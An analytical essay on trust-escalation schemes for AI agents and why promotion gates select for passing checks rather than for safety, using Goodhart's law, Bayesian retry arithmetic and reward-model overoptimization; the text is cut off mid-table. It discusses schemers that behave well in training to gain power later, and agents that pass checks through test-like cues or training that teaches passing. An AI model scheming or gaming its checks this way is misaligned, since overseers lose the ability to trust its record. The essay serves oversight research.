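# Why promoting AI systems that pass safety checks can select for passing rather than for safety, even without deception

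## How AI systems earn autonomy by passing checks

Trust escalation means giving an AI system more autonomy, or fewer constraints, in steps that each depend on its good behaviour so far. The system is often an agent, a program built on a language model that can act through tools such as a code repository, a mailbox or a trading account. It might start by drafting actions for a person to carry out, then act with that person's approval, and eventually act alone. A check is any test, evaluation, audit or record of conduct whose result decides one of these steps. A promotion is the decision to grant the next level of autonomy or to release a new version of the system.

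Organisations turn to such schemes because reviewing everything an agent does saves people little work, while reviewing nothing leaves nobody able to answer for the results. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) starts from this dilemma. People can also be too slow to respond. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026), which describes repair agents already in production, notes that a fault in a large cloud network can spread within seconds, while a human investigation takes minutes to hours.

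Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. They treat autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, so a very capable agent can be kept at a low level. They also suggest certificates that would state how much autonomy an agent may have. The scale defines the levels, and checks determine whether an agent moves from one to the next.

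### The promotion loop

An operator runs the checks on the candidates for promotion. Those that meet the threshold go up a level and gain permissions, while the rest stay where they are, drop down, or go back for repair. The promoted candidates then do more work with less supervision. The traces of that work (logs, corrections, revised instructions, and sometimes new training data) go into the next round of candidates, and the operator runs the checks again.

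Each round of checks and promotions selects some AI systems over others. The promoted group has more of whatever traits the check favors than the full set of candidates. These traits include safety if the check responds to it, but also anything else that helps a system pass.

Weber and Taneja give an unusually explicit version. Autonomy in their scheme belongs to a single skill, and each skill sits in one of four states. In the lowest the agent only observes. In the sandbox state it drafts, and a supervisor reviews every output. Next, it produces outputs that a person must approve before they have any outside effect. In the top state it acts alone under continuous monitoring. The main evidence is the correction rate over a window $W$ of consecutive outputs,

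$$\rho(W) = \frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{x \in W} c(x),$$

where $c(x)$ is 1 if a person had to correct output $x$ and 0 if not. The first move, from observing to the sandbox, needs only a period of observation and a person's authorisation. Every later promotion has to satisfy these conditions together:

- the correction rate is lower than it was three windows earlier;
- it is also at or below a fixed ceiling;
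- where a validated automatic scorer exists, a set share of the outputs in the window clears a quality threshold;
- a human has explicitly authorised the promotion, and the system has a record of it.

The system demotes a skill without human involvement when its correction rate rises above a ceiling or its inputs look too unfamiliar. The skill must then meet all the conditions again and receive a new authorisation before it can be promoted. Weber and Taneja leave the ceiling and most of the other thresholds as symbols for the deploying organisation to fill in. Their pilot reports quality scores from a model judge on 40 to 60 prompts per arm, but no promotions, so it is not evidence of how well the rule selects skills for promotion.

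Read literally, the first condition means that a flawless skill is never promoted, while one that began badly and got better can be, because a skill that needed no corrections three windows ago cannot improve on zero. A real deployment would no doubt fix this, but it is a small example of a rule selecting for what it measures, a falling correction rate, rather than the competence its designers wanted.

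Each correction becomes a preference pair, a record that a reviewer preferred one output to another. At first the system only looks up these pairs when it gets a similar request, which leaves the underlying model unchanged and is easy to undo. Once enough pairs have accumulated, the system can export them to a training step that updates the model. The corrections that decide promotions can therefore also shape the next model considered for promotion.

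A second scheme, in *AI-Augmented CI/CD Pipelines* (Baqar, Naqvi and Khanda, 2025), does set numerical thresholds for its checks. It places agents in the automated chain that takes a software change from a programmer's commit to the live service. The agents decide, for example, whether to withdraw a release that is malfunctioning on a small share of traffic.

| Tier | What the agent may do | Requirement for the next tier |
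|---|---|---|
| T0 | Recommend only | 85% accuracy over 30 decisions |
| T1 | Act after explicit human approval | 90% agreement with approvers over 50 actions |
| T2 | Act alone within bounds, such as rolling back a release that gets at most 20% of traffic | 95% success and zero policy violations over 100 deployments |
| T3 | Act fully, with continuous audit and a kill switch | (top tier) |

The chance that an unsafe agent would pass gates of this size can be calculated from its failure rate. The case study gives little help in estimating that chance. Baqar and colleagues moved one web service through T0, T1 and T2 over eight weeks, but they describe the rollout in terms of time rather than promotion thresholds, and their results are partly simulated. The service never went through the last and strictest gate.

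Other designs differ more in their details than in their overall structure. Malik requires sustained performance on several measures at once, including success rate, unnecessary actions, rollbacks and human overrides. At the highest of the five levels, the agent may refine its own operating procedures based on outcomes, so the promoted system directly writes part of its successor. *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (2026) simulates a scheme with six levels, in which an agent needs three qualifying observations in a row to move up a level, but a single large drop in its readiness score is enough to restrict it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes standing permissions for routine, low-stakes tasks. An agent gets them through a safety certificate or a reputation score above a threshold, and keeps them only while its trust metrics remain acceptable.

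These proposals commonly let AI systems gain autonomy slowly and lose it quickly. This is sensible, but a demotion rule can act only on failures that are recorded.

### What can be a candidate

The candidate for promotion is often a single skill rather than a whole agent. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the reusable skills that agents load for particular tasks, proposes promoting a skill to the top tier of trust after it behaves reliably over several uses, and demoting it after a single safety violation. Larsen and Moghaddam (2026), in *The Agentic Company OS*, also attach trust to skills, so the same sales agent may qualify leads with full autonomy but only draft, and never execute, when negotiating contracts. In their design, only a human may raise a skill's trust level, and they leave open how outcomes should otherwise change it.

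The candidate for promotion can also be a new version of an existing agent. *Soei* (Khan and Kumar K S, 2026), a proposal for recording and verifying the work of coding agents, recommends replaying the same tasks across model and prompt versions, certifying an agent for a level on a given class of task, and demoting it automatically if an upgrade makes it hand back more unverified work. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) goes further in one respect by requiring evidence that applies to the system in its current state. An agent may keep its name and credentials through a change of model, prompt, memory or learned skill, but Shajari does not presume that its old authority survives a change relevant to that authority.

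Each version comes from a recipe, the data and methods used to produce it. A developer who trains several models, releases the one that passes, and builds the next generation the same way has promoted the recipe along with the model, probably without thinking of it as a promotion. Selection can happen at all of these levels at once, and each decision may look fine by itself. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) uses the term "selection-induced boundary drift" for cases where individually admitted promotions add up to a wider scope or authority.

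### The check and the property behind it

Before promoting an AI system, an operator wants to know whether it will act safely with its new permissions, including when nobody is watching. No check measures this, so the operator has to infer it from checks that measure something related and easier to observe.

Checks vary a good deal in how closely they track safety. The correction rate, for example, falls when the agent gets better, but it also falls when the reviewer stops reading carefully, a problem that Weber and Taneja acknowledge. They recommend monitoring the reviewer's attention by occasionally planting errors to see whether anyone notices. Agreement with approvers, the gate from T1 to T2 in the deployment scheme, has a similar gap. It measures whether the agent proposes what people approve, which is the same as proposing what is safe only if the approvers can tell what is safe.

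Khan and Kumar K S examined 45 working sessions with a coding agent, all from one developer using one product, and looked for independent verification after the agent's last edit. They estimate that 23.4% of the episodes in which the agent changed code ended without any (95% interval: 17.1% to 35.7%). Of 322 to-do items that the agent marked complete after editing, 186 had no verification between the edit and the mark. An operator who promoted this agent based on its own completion reports would be using a poor check. The study's label "verified" is a better measure, but it means only that a check ran after the last edit, not that the code is correct. The study's prototype does not yet record outcomes, so a test that ran and failed still counts as verification.

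An agent's current permissions also limit the evidence it can produce, and better instruments won't remove that limit. As *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) observes, an agent cannot show that it handles a deployment tool safely if it has never been able to invoke one. So the case for promoting an agent usually rests on its conduct at the level below.

### Four ways to a false pass

A false pass occurs when a candidate passes a check but lacks the safety property the check is meant to show. For example, a deployment agent at T2 might pass a check meant to show that it blocks harmful releases, even though it would let some through.

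The agent may pass by luck. It might occasionally make a bad decision, but not during the hundred deployments in its trial.

The agent may pass its checks because of a habit that matches safe conduct only in the tested cases. For example, it may have learned to roll back a release whenever error rates rise. If every harmful release in the trial raised the error rate, the agent will have a perfect record, but it will not stop a release that corrupts data without causing errors. More trials of the same kind would not expose this habit, though they would probably expose an agent that had passed by luck. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) gives a simple example involving goals. A model rewarded for collecting gold coins, in an environment where nothing else is gold, may learn the goal of getting gold things in general. It will score perfectly until it encounters some other gold object, such as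 a gold cupcake.

Good behaviour may also depend on cues that are typical of tests. Suppose training rewarded caution mostly in environments with tidy synthetic data and certain file names. The agent can then learn to link caution to those features and be less careful in a live system that lacks them. This requires only a learned association between surface features and behaviour, so it can happen even if the agent doesn't know it is being tested.

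The remaining route is strategic deception, where the system behaves well because it reasons that doing so will win it trust or avoid correction. Carlsmith uses the word "schemers" for models that understand their training process and perform well in it to gain power later, for themselves or for other AIs. In 2023, he put his subjective probability of this outcome at about 25%, given ordinary training methods and a goal-directed model sophisticated enough to scheme. He distinguishes scheming from the gold-coin case, where the model that goes for the cupcake has the wrong goal but isn't hiding anything.

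An AI system can pass a safety check without being safe through luck, narrow habits or a response to test-like cues. None of these requires intent, so they can arise in systems much too simple to scheme, and an operator who could rule out scheming would still have to deal with them. A tired reviewer or a loose threshold makes it easier to pass in any of these ways. The pass looks the same in each case, so an operator can't tell from the record of passes alone how a candidate passed.

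### Goodhart's law

The general name for this trouble is Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that a regularity seen in the data tends to break down once somebody leans on it to control things. The popular version is shorter: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. Both are too loose to show what goes wrong in a given promotion scheme. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, tightened the idea with a model that happens to describe a promotion gate exactly. A regulator cares about a goal $G$ but can observe only a proxy $M$, so it picks a threshold $c$ and admits every state $s$ with $M(s) \ge c$. The link between $M$ and $G$ can then fail in different ways:

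- Regressional: selecting on an imperfect measure also selects for the error in the measure.
- Extremal: selection pushes into a region where the old relation between measure and goal no longer holds.
- Causal: the regulator intervenes in the system, and the intervention breaks the link.
- Adversarial: an agent whose goals differ from the regulator's breaks the link.

Regressional Goodhart describes the case where candidates score well partly by luck. If $M$ is $G$ plus random noise, high-scoring candidates tend to have both high quality and favourable noise, so their true quality is predictably lower than their scores. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to drafting basketball players on height alone and calls it the easiest variant to beat, since a statistician who knows how noisy the measure is can discount the score. Manheim and Garrabrant say that it cannot be avoided. Both claims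 can be true, because discounting corrects the operator's expectations but does not undo the noise's effect on which candidates were promoted.

The harm from noise depends on its distribution. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same sum of goal and error and finds only a weak effect when the error is normally distributed. If the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, $M$ and $G$ become negatively correlated among the top values of $M$, and a stricter threshold may admit worse candidates. This is probably less of a worry for gates like those in the deployment scheme than for scores with no upper limit, because a success rate can't exceed 100%.

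Extremal Goodhart fits the narrow habit, though a little loosely. In the original model, the extreme score takes the system into new conditions, while in trust escalation the promotion itself often does so by assigning tasks that no check covered. In both cases, the proxy was a fair guide in the conditions people had examined, but the candidate then left those conditions.

These two variants need only selection. Causal Goodhart needs someone to act on the system, so it covers training pressure, the change in a model caused by training that uses the results of checks. Manheim and Garrabrant imagine students who take two correlated tests. If a teacher drills general test-taking skill, that changes one cause of the correlation, and a good result on one test is then likely to be a weaker sign of a good result on the other. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a machine-learning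 example. Informative answers tend to be long, so a model trained to score answers may learn to score longer answers higher, and optimizing for that score then produces longer answers that are no better. Dependence on test-like cues is also a case of causal Goodhart if training on the checks produced it. Manheim and Garrabrant also mention, but don't develop, evolutionary selection, in which each round of states grows out of those selected before. This describes a lineage of models in which each inherits weights, data or methods from the last.

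Adversarial Goodhart fits strategic deception, but the agent in its definition can also be a person or a team. A supplier who knows the thresholds and wants a contract, or a product team that wants its model released by a deadline, can break the link between score and safety just as well as the AI can.

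## What a passed check shows, and how retries weaken it

A pass is evidence of safety, and its strength depends on how common safe candidates were before the check and how much more often they pass it than unsafe ones do. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, combines the two. If $A$ means that a candidate is safe and $T$ means that it passes, then

$$\frac{P(A\mid T)}{P(\neg A\mid T)}=\frac{P(T\mid A)}{P(T\mid \neg A)}\times\frac{P(A)}{P(\neg A)}.$$

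The last fraction is the prior odds of safety, and the fraction before it is the check's likelihood ratio. If safe and unsafe candidates pass equally often, that ratio is 1 and a pass does not change the odds.

### Discarding failures or training on them

In 2025, alignment researchers debated a thought experiment that puts round numbers into this formula. A developer has a long list of ideas for training an aligned model, one that reliably does what its developers intend. Only 10% of the ideas work. The developer also has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. For every misaligned model that fails, some small change to its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) would make it pass while leaving it just as misaligned.

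Suppose the developer saves the test for the end of training, throws away any model that fails, and trains a new one from another random idea until one passes. Out of 100 models, 10 are aligned and 9 of those pass. The other 90 are misaligned, and 9 of those pass too. So a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. Since 18 models in 100 pass, the developer needs between five and six training runs on average.

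Suppose the developer instead adds a penalty to the training objective for failing the test. The chance that the resulting model is aligned is then probably about 10%, the same as with no test. Training can turn a misaligned model that would have failed into a similar misaligned model that passes, which takes a much smaller change than making it aligned. If training always does this, every model passes, so the likelihood ratio is 1 instead of 9, and the odds of alignment stay at 1 to 9.

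The 50% follows exactly from the assumptions. The developer picks ideas blindly, and the test decides only which models to keep, so the first model to pass is a random one of the models that would pass. The 10% depends on gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights step by step. The set-up specifies how far a failing misaligned model is from a passing one, but it doesn't specify the path training will take, so the 10% is a judgement.

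*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the thought experiment, questions this second half. Bayes' rule holds for any training method, but training on a test can change the prior odds as well as the likelihood ratio. With the numbers above, training on the test does as well as discarding failures if it raises the share of aligned models from 10% to 50%, and better if it raises the share further. The reply suggests this might happen if a developer applies the test early, while the model is too weak to fake a pass and its values are still forming. Training could then steer the model towards alignment before it becomes capable of getting round the test.

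Training on a test can also lower the share of aligned models. The same reply describes a hypothetical test that rewards a model for confessing few mistakes. A mostly aligned model that still makes some mistakes would struggle to pass, while a dishonest one could pass by never admitting any. Even if failing and passing models are close together, a small penalty may change little, because the rest of the training objective may already push strongly towards one or the other. The thought experiment gives a good reason to distrust a test that has become part of training, but only experiments can measure how much weaker such a test becomes.

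Discarding models that fail a check helps little when few models are aligned and the check is weak. If only 1% of ideas for producing an aligned model work, and aligned models are just twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a pass raises the odds that a model is aligned from 1:99 to 2:99, or about a 2% chance. Keeping the test out of training, however carefully, doesn't improve that figure.

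### When training ideas succeed or fail together

The thought experiment also assumes that each training idea has an independent 10% chance of success. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* calls this very unrealistic. Successive training runs may differ only in a few settings, and even very different ideas come from one community of researchers with the same data and gaps in understanding. If alignment is harder than they think, most of their ideas will fail together.

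In the extreme case, either every idea on the list works or none does. Suppose the chance that they all work is 10%. A model that passes on the first draw then has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the first model fails and the second passes, the two results cancel, and the chance is back at 10%. After two failures and a pass, it is about 1%. A developer who keeps drawing will always get a pass eventually, so they end up with an aligned model exactly 10% of the time, the same as if they had used the first model without testing it.

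In a milder and more believable case, it is equally likely that a fifth of the ideas work or that none do. The average is still 10%, and a model that passes on the first draw still has a 50% chance of being aligned. But if the developer keeps drawing until a model passes, that model is aligned only about 35% of the time, because the developer eventually gets a pass even if none of the ideas work.

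So the evidence should include the number of failures before a pass. An operator who sees only the passing model's certificate can't tell whether it was the first candidate or the fortieth, and will be too confident if it was the fortieth. The reply recommends using a good test to learn which training ideas are bad and dropping them, which it argues is better than drawing another candidate at random. But if a training run costs $10 billion, the reply's own figure, an organisation might discard several failed models before it abandons the policy of discarding failures. Each failure would then add to both the evidence for stopping and the temptation to accept the next pass.

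### Adding a second test

Suppose again that the ideas are independent, and that the developer has two tests, each right 90% of the time, whose errors are unrelated. The likelihood ratios multiply, so two passes turn odds of 1 to 9 into 9 to 1, a 90% chance of alignment. But more runs fail, because only 9% of models pass both tests, and the developer needs about eleven runs on average to get one that does.

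It is a strong assumption that the two tests' errors are unrelated. If the second test is a copy of the first and makes the same mistakes on the same models, every model that passed once passes again, and the chance that a passing model is aligned stays at 50%. Most pairs of real tests fall between these two cases. Suppose that, among models that passed the first test, 95% of the aligned ones and half of the misaligned ones also pass the second. The chance that a model passing both is aligned is then about 66%. Two tests written by one team from one list of worries may well be more alike than a reader would guess from their names.

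### Retries

Running the same test again can help, hurt or do nothing, depending on why the test makes mistakes and on how the operator combines the results. Repeating the test won't expose a system that passes because of a narrow habit that fits the test, but a system that passed by luck may fail the next run.

Suppose the errors are all luck and a candidate may keep trying until it passes, up to some limit. If it passes a single attempt with probability $p$, it passes at least one of $N$ attempts with probability

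$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

Aligned candidates gain little from extra attempts, because 90% of them pass the first time anyway. Misaligned candidates gain a great deal:

| Attempts allowed | Misaligned candidates that eventually pass | Chance that a passing candidate is aligned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 50% |
| 2 | 19% | 37% |
| 3 | 27% | 29% |
| 7 | 52% | 18% |
| 20 | 88% | 11% |

If instead the operator ran the test seven times on every candidate and required at least four passes, a candidate that qualified would have about a 98% chance of being aligned. The fourth row of the table uses the same test and number of runs, but its retry rule ignores earlier failures once a candidate passes, while the majority rule counts them.

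*Retake Opportunities, Pass Probabilities, and Preparation for Exams* (Bertola, 2024) studies the same formula in universities. Repeated measurements usually average out luck, but retakes don't, because only the students who fail come back. A poorly prepared student who passes by luck never has to sit the exam again, so a later attempt can't correct the result. Bertola compares this to a person who refuses to believe a positive COVID test and keeps testing until one comes back negative.

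Retakes also change how people prepare. In Bertola's model, students who can study between attempts do best to sit the exam early with little preparation, since some will pass by luck and the rest can study later. In Italy, a 1938 law limited retakes to one a year until 1989, when the government let universities set their own rules. The law school in Bari now holds at least 11 exam sessions a year. A team developing an AI system has a similar incentive if failing a check only means spending the time to run it again. The team can submit an early version and leave the hard safety work for later, and sometimes the early version will pass.

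Drug manufacturers ran into this problem decades ago. They test samples from each lot against a specification, and some responded to a failing result by testing more samples until one passed, then accepting the whole lot, a practice the industry calls "testing into compliance". BioPharm International calls this the most significant abuse of statistical methods in handling failing results, and reports that it became a major problem after a 1993 lawsuit between the US government and Barr Laboratories.

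The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected to retesting without a proper investigation, as Outsourcing-Pharma's *New FDA guidance for out-of-specification test results* (2006) explains, but it did not ban retests. Its guidance covers an investigation that begins in the laboratory and, where the findings call for it, extends to the production process and the raw materials. The agency's most recent guidance on the subject is *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022). The same distinction applies to AI systems. It is reasonable to rerun a check because the test server crashed, but an unexplained failure should stay on the record.

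### A hundred clean runs

Many promotion gates require a series of clean runs instead of a single pass. The strictest gate in Baqar and colleagues' deployment scheme, for example, allows no policy violations in 100 deployments. An agent that breaks policy in 1% of its runs, independently each time, has a chance of $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, of completing 100 clean runs. An agent that breaks policy in 5% of runs has a chance of only 0.6%, so the gate is good at stopping frequent violators. To reduce the first agent's chance to 5%, the operator would have to require about 300 clean runs.

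A hundred runs without a violation also do little to distinguish a moderately unsafe agent from a much safer one. An agent that breaks policy once in a thousand runs will complete a hundred runs without a violation about 90% of the time. The likelihood ratio between this agent and one that breaks policy in 1% of runs is therefore only about 2.5.

Retries can slip into such a gate without anyone deciding to allow them. Suppose a violation merely sets the count back to zero, and the agent carries on working at the same level. The average number of runs until a streak of $n$ clean ones, for an agent that behaves well with probability $q$ on each run, is

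$$\frac{q^{-n}-1}{1-q}.$$

The 1% offender needs about 173 runs on average to reach a streak of 100. The gate seemed to stop this agent almost two times in three, but it only delays it, typically by fewer than 100 extra runs. The 5% offender would need nearly 3,400 runs on average, which is a substantial obstacle, though an agent that does many runs might still pass.

Adding candidates has much the same effect as adding attempts. If an operator puts five agents through the gate, and each breaks policy in 1% of runs, the chance that at least one completes all 100 runs without a violation is about 90%. If only one passes, the operator may describe it as the only one of five agents to meet a demanding standard, even though all five are equally unsafe and it passed by luck.

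### Why the best scorer is less safe than its score

In that last example the candidates did not differ at all, so their scores differed only by luck. Usually candidates differ in both. In the earlier notation, a candidate's score is $M = G + \varepsilon$, where $G$ is now its true safety and $\varepsilon$ its luck, each measured from the average. Assume that the two are independent and follow normal distributions, the familiar bell curve. The reliability of the check, $r$, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in safety:

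$$r=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\mathrm{Var}(G)+\mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon)}.$$

Because luck is unrelated to safety, the covariance of $G$ and $M$ is just $\mathrm{Var}(G)$. The best prediction of a candidate's safety from its score is therefore

$$E[G\mid M]=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(G,M)}{\mathrm{Var}(M)}\,M=rM.$$

With a reliability of 0.5, an operator should expect half of any lead over the average to be luck. This effect, called regression to the mean, is largest for the top scorer. Among 20 candidates, the best score is on average about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The candidate with that score is only about 0.93 safer than average, in the same units, and its expected score on a retest is also 0.93. Among 100 candidates, the best score rises to about 2.51 and the winner's safety to about 1.25, so testing more candidates produces a safer winner but also inflates its score more.

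Auction theorists call the same effect the winner's curse. When many bidders estimate the value of one object, the highest bid tends to come from whoever overestimated most, so a bidder who doesn't allow for this tends to lose money when they win.

Selection still helps, because the winner of 20 is nearly one standard deviation safer than a random candidate. The danger is in comparing its raw score with a fixed requirement. Suppose an agent needs a true safety of at least 1.5 to work unsupervised, a level that only about 1.7% of all candidates reach. A candidate that scores 1.87 appears to meet the requirement easily, but the chance that it does is only about 13%. That is almost eight times the chance for a random candidate, though promoting the candidate would still probably be a mistake.

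With better measurement, the winner is safer and its score is more accurate. If the operator tests each of the 20 candidates four times and averages the results, reliability rises from 0.5 to 0.8. The winner is about 1.18 safer than average, up from 0.93, and its score overstates its safety by about 0.3, down from 0.93.

### When extreme luck removes the gain

The steady gain in the last example depends on luck having thin tails, meaning that extreme errors are very rare. Suppose instead that one candidate in a hundred triggers a fault in the scoring program that gives it a higher score than any honest candidate could reach, and that these candidates are as safe as the others on average. Then, past some point, a larger field makes the outcome worse. In a field of 20, the chance that such a candidate wins is 18%, and the expected gain in safety falls from 0.93 without the fault to about 0.76.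 In a field of 100, it falls from 1.25 to about 0.46. In a field of 500, a faulty score wins more than 99% of the time, and the operator gains almost nothing over picking at random.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove general results of this kind. Their main subject is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a language model trains against a reward model, a second model that has learned to score answers the way people would. They also analyse plain selection, where one keeps everything that scores above a threshold $c$ and then makes the threshold stricter. Suppose that the error is independent of the goal and heavy-tailed, so that when two errors add up to something very large, one of them almost always accounts for most of it. Suppose also that the goal has a finite average and that its own tail is sufficiently thinner. Then

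$$\lim_{c\to\infty}E[G\mid M\ge c]=E[G].$$

A strict enough threshold then selects candidates that are no better than average, because an extremely high score is much more likely to come from one huge error than from extremely high quality. If the error instead has a tail that thins out faster than any exponential curve, as a normal distribution does, and quality has no upper limit, expected quality rises without limit as the threshold gets stricter.

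The good half of this result requires error and quality to be independent, and Kwa and colleagues think real reward models violate this condition. They give a small example in which thin tails are not enough. Quality follows a standard normal distribution, and the score is exact for candidates more than one standard deviation from the average. For everyone else, the score has an error variance of 4. Very high scores then come almost entirely from candidates near the average, because a candidate truly five standard deviations above average is rarer than one in a million, while an average one with a large positive error is fairly common. Kwa and colleagues state that expected quality tends back to the average as the threshold rises. I calculate that it tends to one standard deviation above the average, but either way the unlimited gains disappear, even though every score is unbiased.

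Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with about 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, to see which kind of error is realistic. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens (the word fragments that language models process) with each model, and used the larger one to score 16,000 sequences written by a chat model. They also searched for sequences that would earn extreme rewards. The scores looked thin-tailed, apart from an ambiguous result for the larger model on random tokens. This suggests that the errors are thin-tailed but doesn't prove it, because the search covered only a tiny part of the possible inputs. Earlier experiments had found that optimizing hard for a reward model's score eventually makes answers worse. Kwa and colleagues suspect this happens more because error and quality are dependent than because the errors are heavy-tailed.

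When a promotion gate's score has a ceiling, rare, extreme errors are probably less of a worry than errors concentrated in a particular kind of candidate. A narrow habit produces concentrated errors, and the ceiling does not protect against them.

### The Peter principle

Economists have studied a similar problem in how organisations promote employees. The Peter principle, from a satirical book of 1969, holds that employees rise to their level of incompetence. Lazear's *The Peter Principle* (2003) argues that much of this pattern is regression to the mean. It splits performance into lasting ability and a temporary component, which may be luck or measurement error. People who meet the standard for promotion tend to have benefited from the temporary component, which doesn't carry over to the next period. In Lazear's simplest illustration, a firm promotes everyone who tosses three heads in a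 row. On average, one person in eight is promoted, and seven in eight of those promoted fail when asked to do it again.

Performance drops after promotion even under the best possible rule, but the people promoted under that rule are, on average, good enough for the job. A firm that understands the statistics sets the bar above the ability the job requires, at least when the harder job suits fewer than half of its workers. In Lazear's example, lasting ability and luck vary equally, and the harder job is worth giving to anyone with an ability of at least 2. He puts the best bar at 4.01, which closely matches the formula above, since at a reliability of 0.5 a score of 4 predicts an ability of 2. When luck is small, the best bar is only slightly above 2. The noisier the measure, the more a firm also gains by waiting for a second period of evidence before deciding.

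Lazear supports this reading by observing that firms rarely reverse promotions, which they would do often if most were mistakes. That argument is weaker for AI agents because an agent with wide permissions can do harm that nobody records, whereas a sales manager's bad quarter is easy to notice. A low rate of demotion may therefore only mean that few people are checking for harm.

He also offers a second version of the model, in which the temporary component is a talent for the old job that has no bearing on the new one. The decline is calculated the same way, but a longer trial is no longer a remedy, because it averages out luck but not a talent that affects performance every day until the promotion.

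Data from real firms suggest that this kind of mismatch matters. *Promotions and the Peter Principle* (Benson, Li and Shue, 2019) followed 38,843 sales workers at 131 US firms between 2005 and 2011, of whom 1,553 became managers. Firms were more likely to promote workers who sold more. But among those promoted, the ones who had sold more tended to be worse managers, measured by how much they improved their subordinates' sales.

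That correlation alone could mislead. A firm that promotes a weak seller has presumably noticed some other strength, so weak sellers who become managers are an unusual group. Benson and colleagues therefore looked at marginal promotions, ones that happened only because the firm was promoting many people that month. Among the people promoted this way, strong sellers still made worse managers than weak sellers did, which indicates that firms had held good salespeople to a lower standard for promotion. The study also reports evidence that the mean reversion Lazear described does not explain its results.

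Benson and colleagues estimate that a rule designed only to pick good managers would have raised average managerial quality by 30%. It would have given more weight to experience of working with colleagues on sales, which predicted good management but did not consistently lead to promotion. They do not conclude that the firms were wrong, because the prospect of promotion also motivates people to sell. That defence is less useful to an operator promoting an AI agent, since a deployed agent doesn't need the prospect of promotion to work hard. The firms also seem to have recognised the harm a poor match could do, since they gave less weight to sales in promotion decisions where managers led large teams.

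## What happens when failed checks feed back into training

Selecting among candidate models does not change them. An operator can also respond to a failed check by training the candidate to fix the problem, which puts training pressure on the model. This pressure can make the model safer, but it can also teach the model to pass the check without changing how it behaves elsewhere.

### From a failed check to a changed model

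Take the deployment agent that rolls back a release whenever error rates rise. Suppose a new check includes a release that corrupts customer records without causing errors, and the agent lets it through. The developers then write a few hundred similar cases. They may show the model transcripts in which an agent stops the release, so that it learns to imitate them (supervised fine-tuning). Or they may let the agent act in these cases and reward it for stopping the release (reinforcement learning). Either way, training repeats some version of one small step:

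$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $\eta$ for the step size, and $L$ for the loss, which measures how far the model's behaviour in the training cases is from what the developers want. Each step moves the weights in the direction that locally lowers the loss fastest.

If the agent now passes, it may have learned to verify the data before every release, as the developers hoped. It may instead have memorised details of the training cases, such as the names of the damaged tables. Or it may verify data only in settings that look like the training cases, for instance when the database is small and full of invented customers.

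The loss depends only on what the agent does in training, so it is the same in all these cases. Gradient descent does not inherently favour the safe disposition. Which disposition the model learns depends on its starting weights and on which features of the training cases lower the loss fastest. Training may favour simple rules, but the safe rule need not be the simplest one that fits.

In a toy model of how this can go wrong, an agent's caution is $w_h h + w_t t$, where $h$ measures signs of real danger and $t$ measures signs of a test-like setting. The developers want caution to equal 1. In every training case $h=1$ and $t=3$, so the test-like signs are more conspicuous than the signs of danger. If both weights start at zero and the loss is the squared error, each training step changes $w_t$ three times as much as $w_h$. Training ends at $w_h=0.1$ and $w_t=0.3$, which gives a caution of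 1. In a live system with the same danger but no test-like signs, caution is only 0.1.

In this toy model, adding training cases that contain danger but no test-like signs fixes the problem, because only $w_h=1$ and $w_t=0$ then fit all the data. Developers of a real model can't list the cues so neatly, and they may not notice that two features always occur together.

*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) notes that shortcuts of this kind are common in machine learning. In one of its experiments, the word "ambiance" correlates with certain sentiment scores in the training reviews, and the correlation reverses in the test.

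Safety may be especially hard to learn from examples. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) compares models that imitate a safe teacher with models that imitate one that does the same tasks but ignores safety. The two teachers are about equally easy to imitate on the training tasks, but the safe one is considerably harder to imitate on new tasks. According to the paper, this is because what counts as safe depends on the task in complicated ways.

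### How far training can push a score

The harm also depends on how strongly training optimises for passing the checks. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this for reward models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy models on most of those labels. They then optimised a language model's answers for a proxy's score and evaluated the results with the gold model.

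They did this in two ways. Best-of-$n$ sampling draws $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, so it selects without training. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. For both, they measured how far the answers had moved from the original model's using KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. With $d$ as the square root of that divergence, the gain in gold score was

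$$R_{\text{bon}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the methods and vary with the proxy. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets the early gain and $\beta$ the later decline. Setting the derivative to zero gives the peak:

| Method | Distance at the peak | Distance at which the whole gain is gone |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-$n$ | $\alpha/(2\beta)$ | $\alpha/\beta$ |
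| Reinforcement learning | $e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta}$ |

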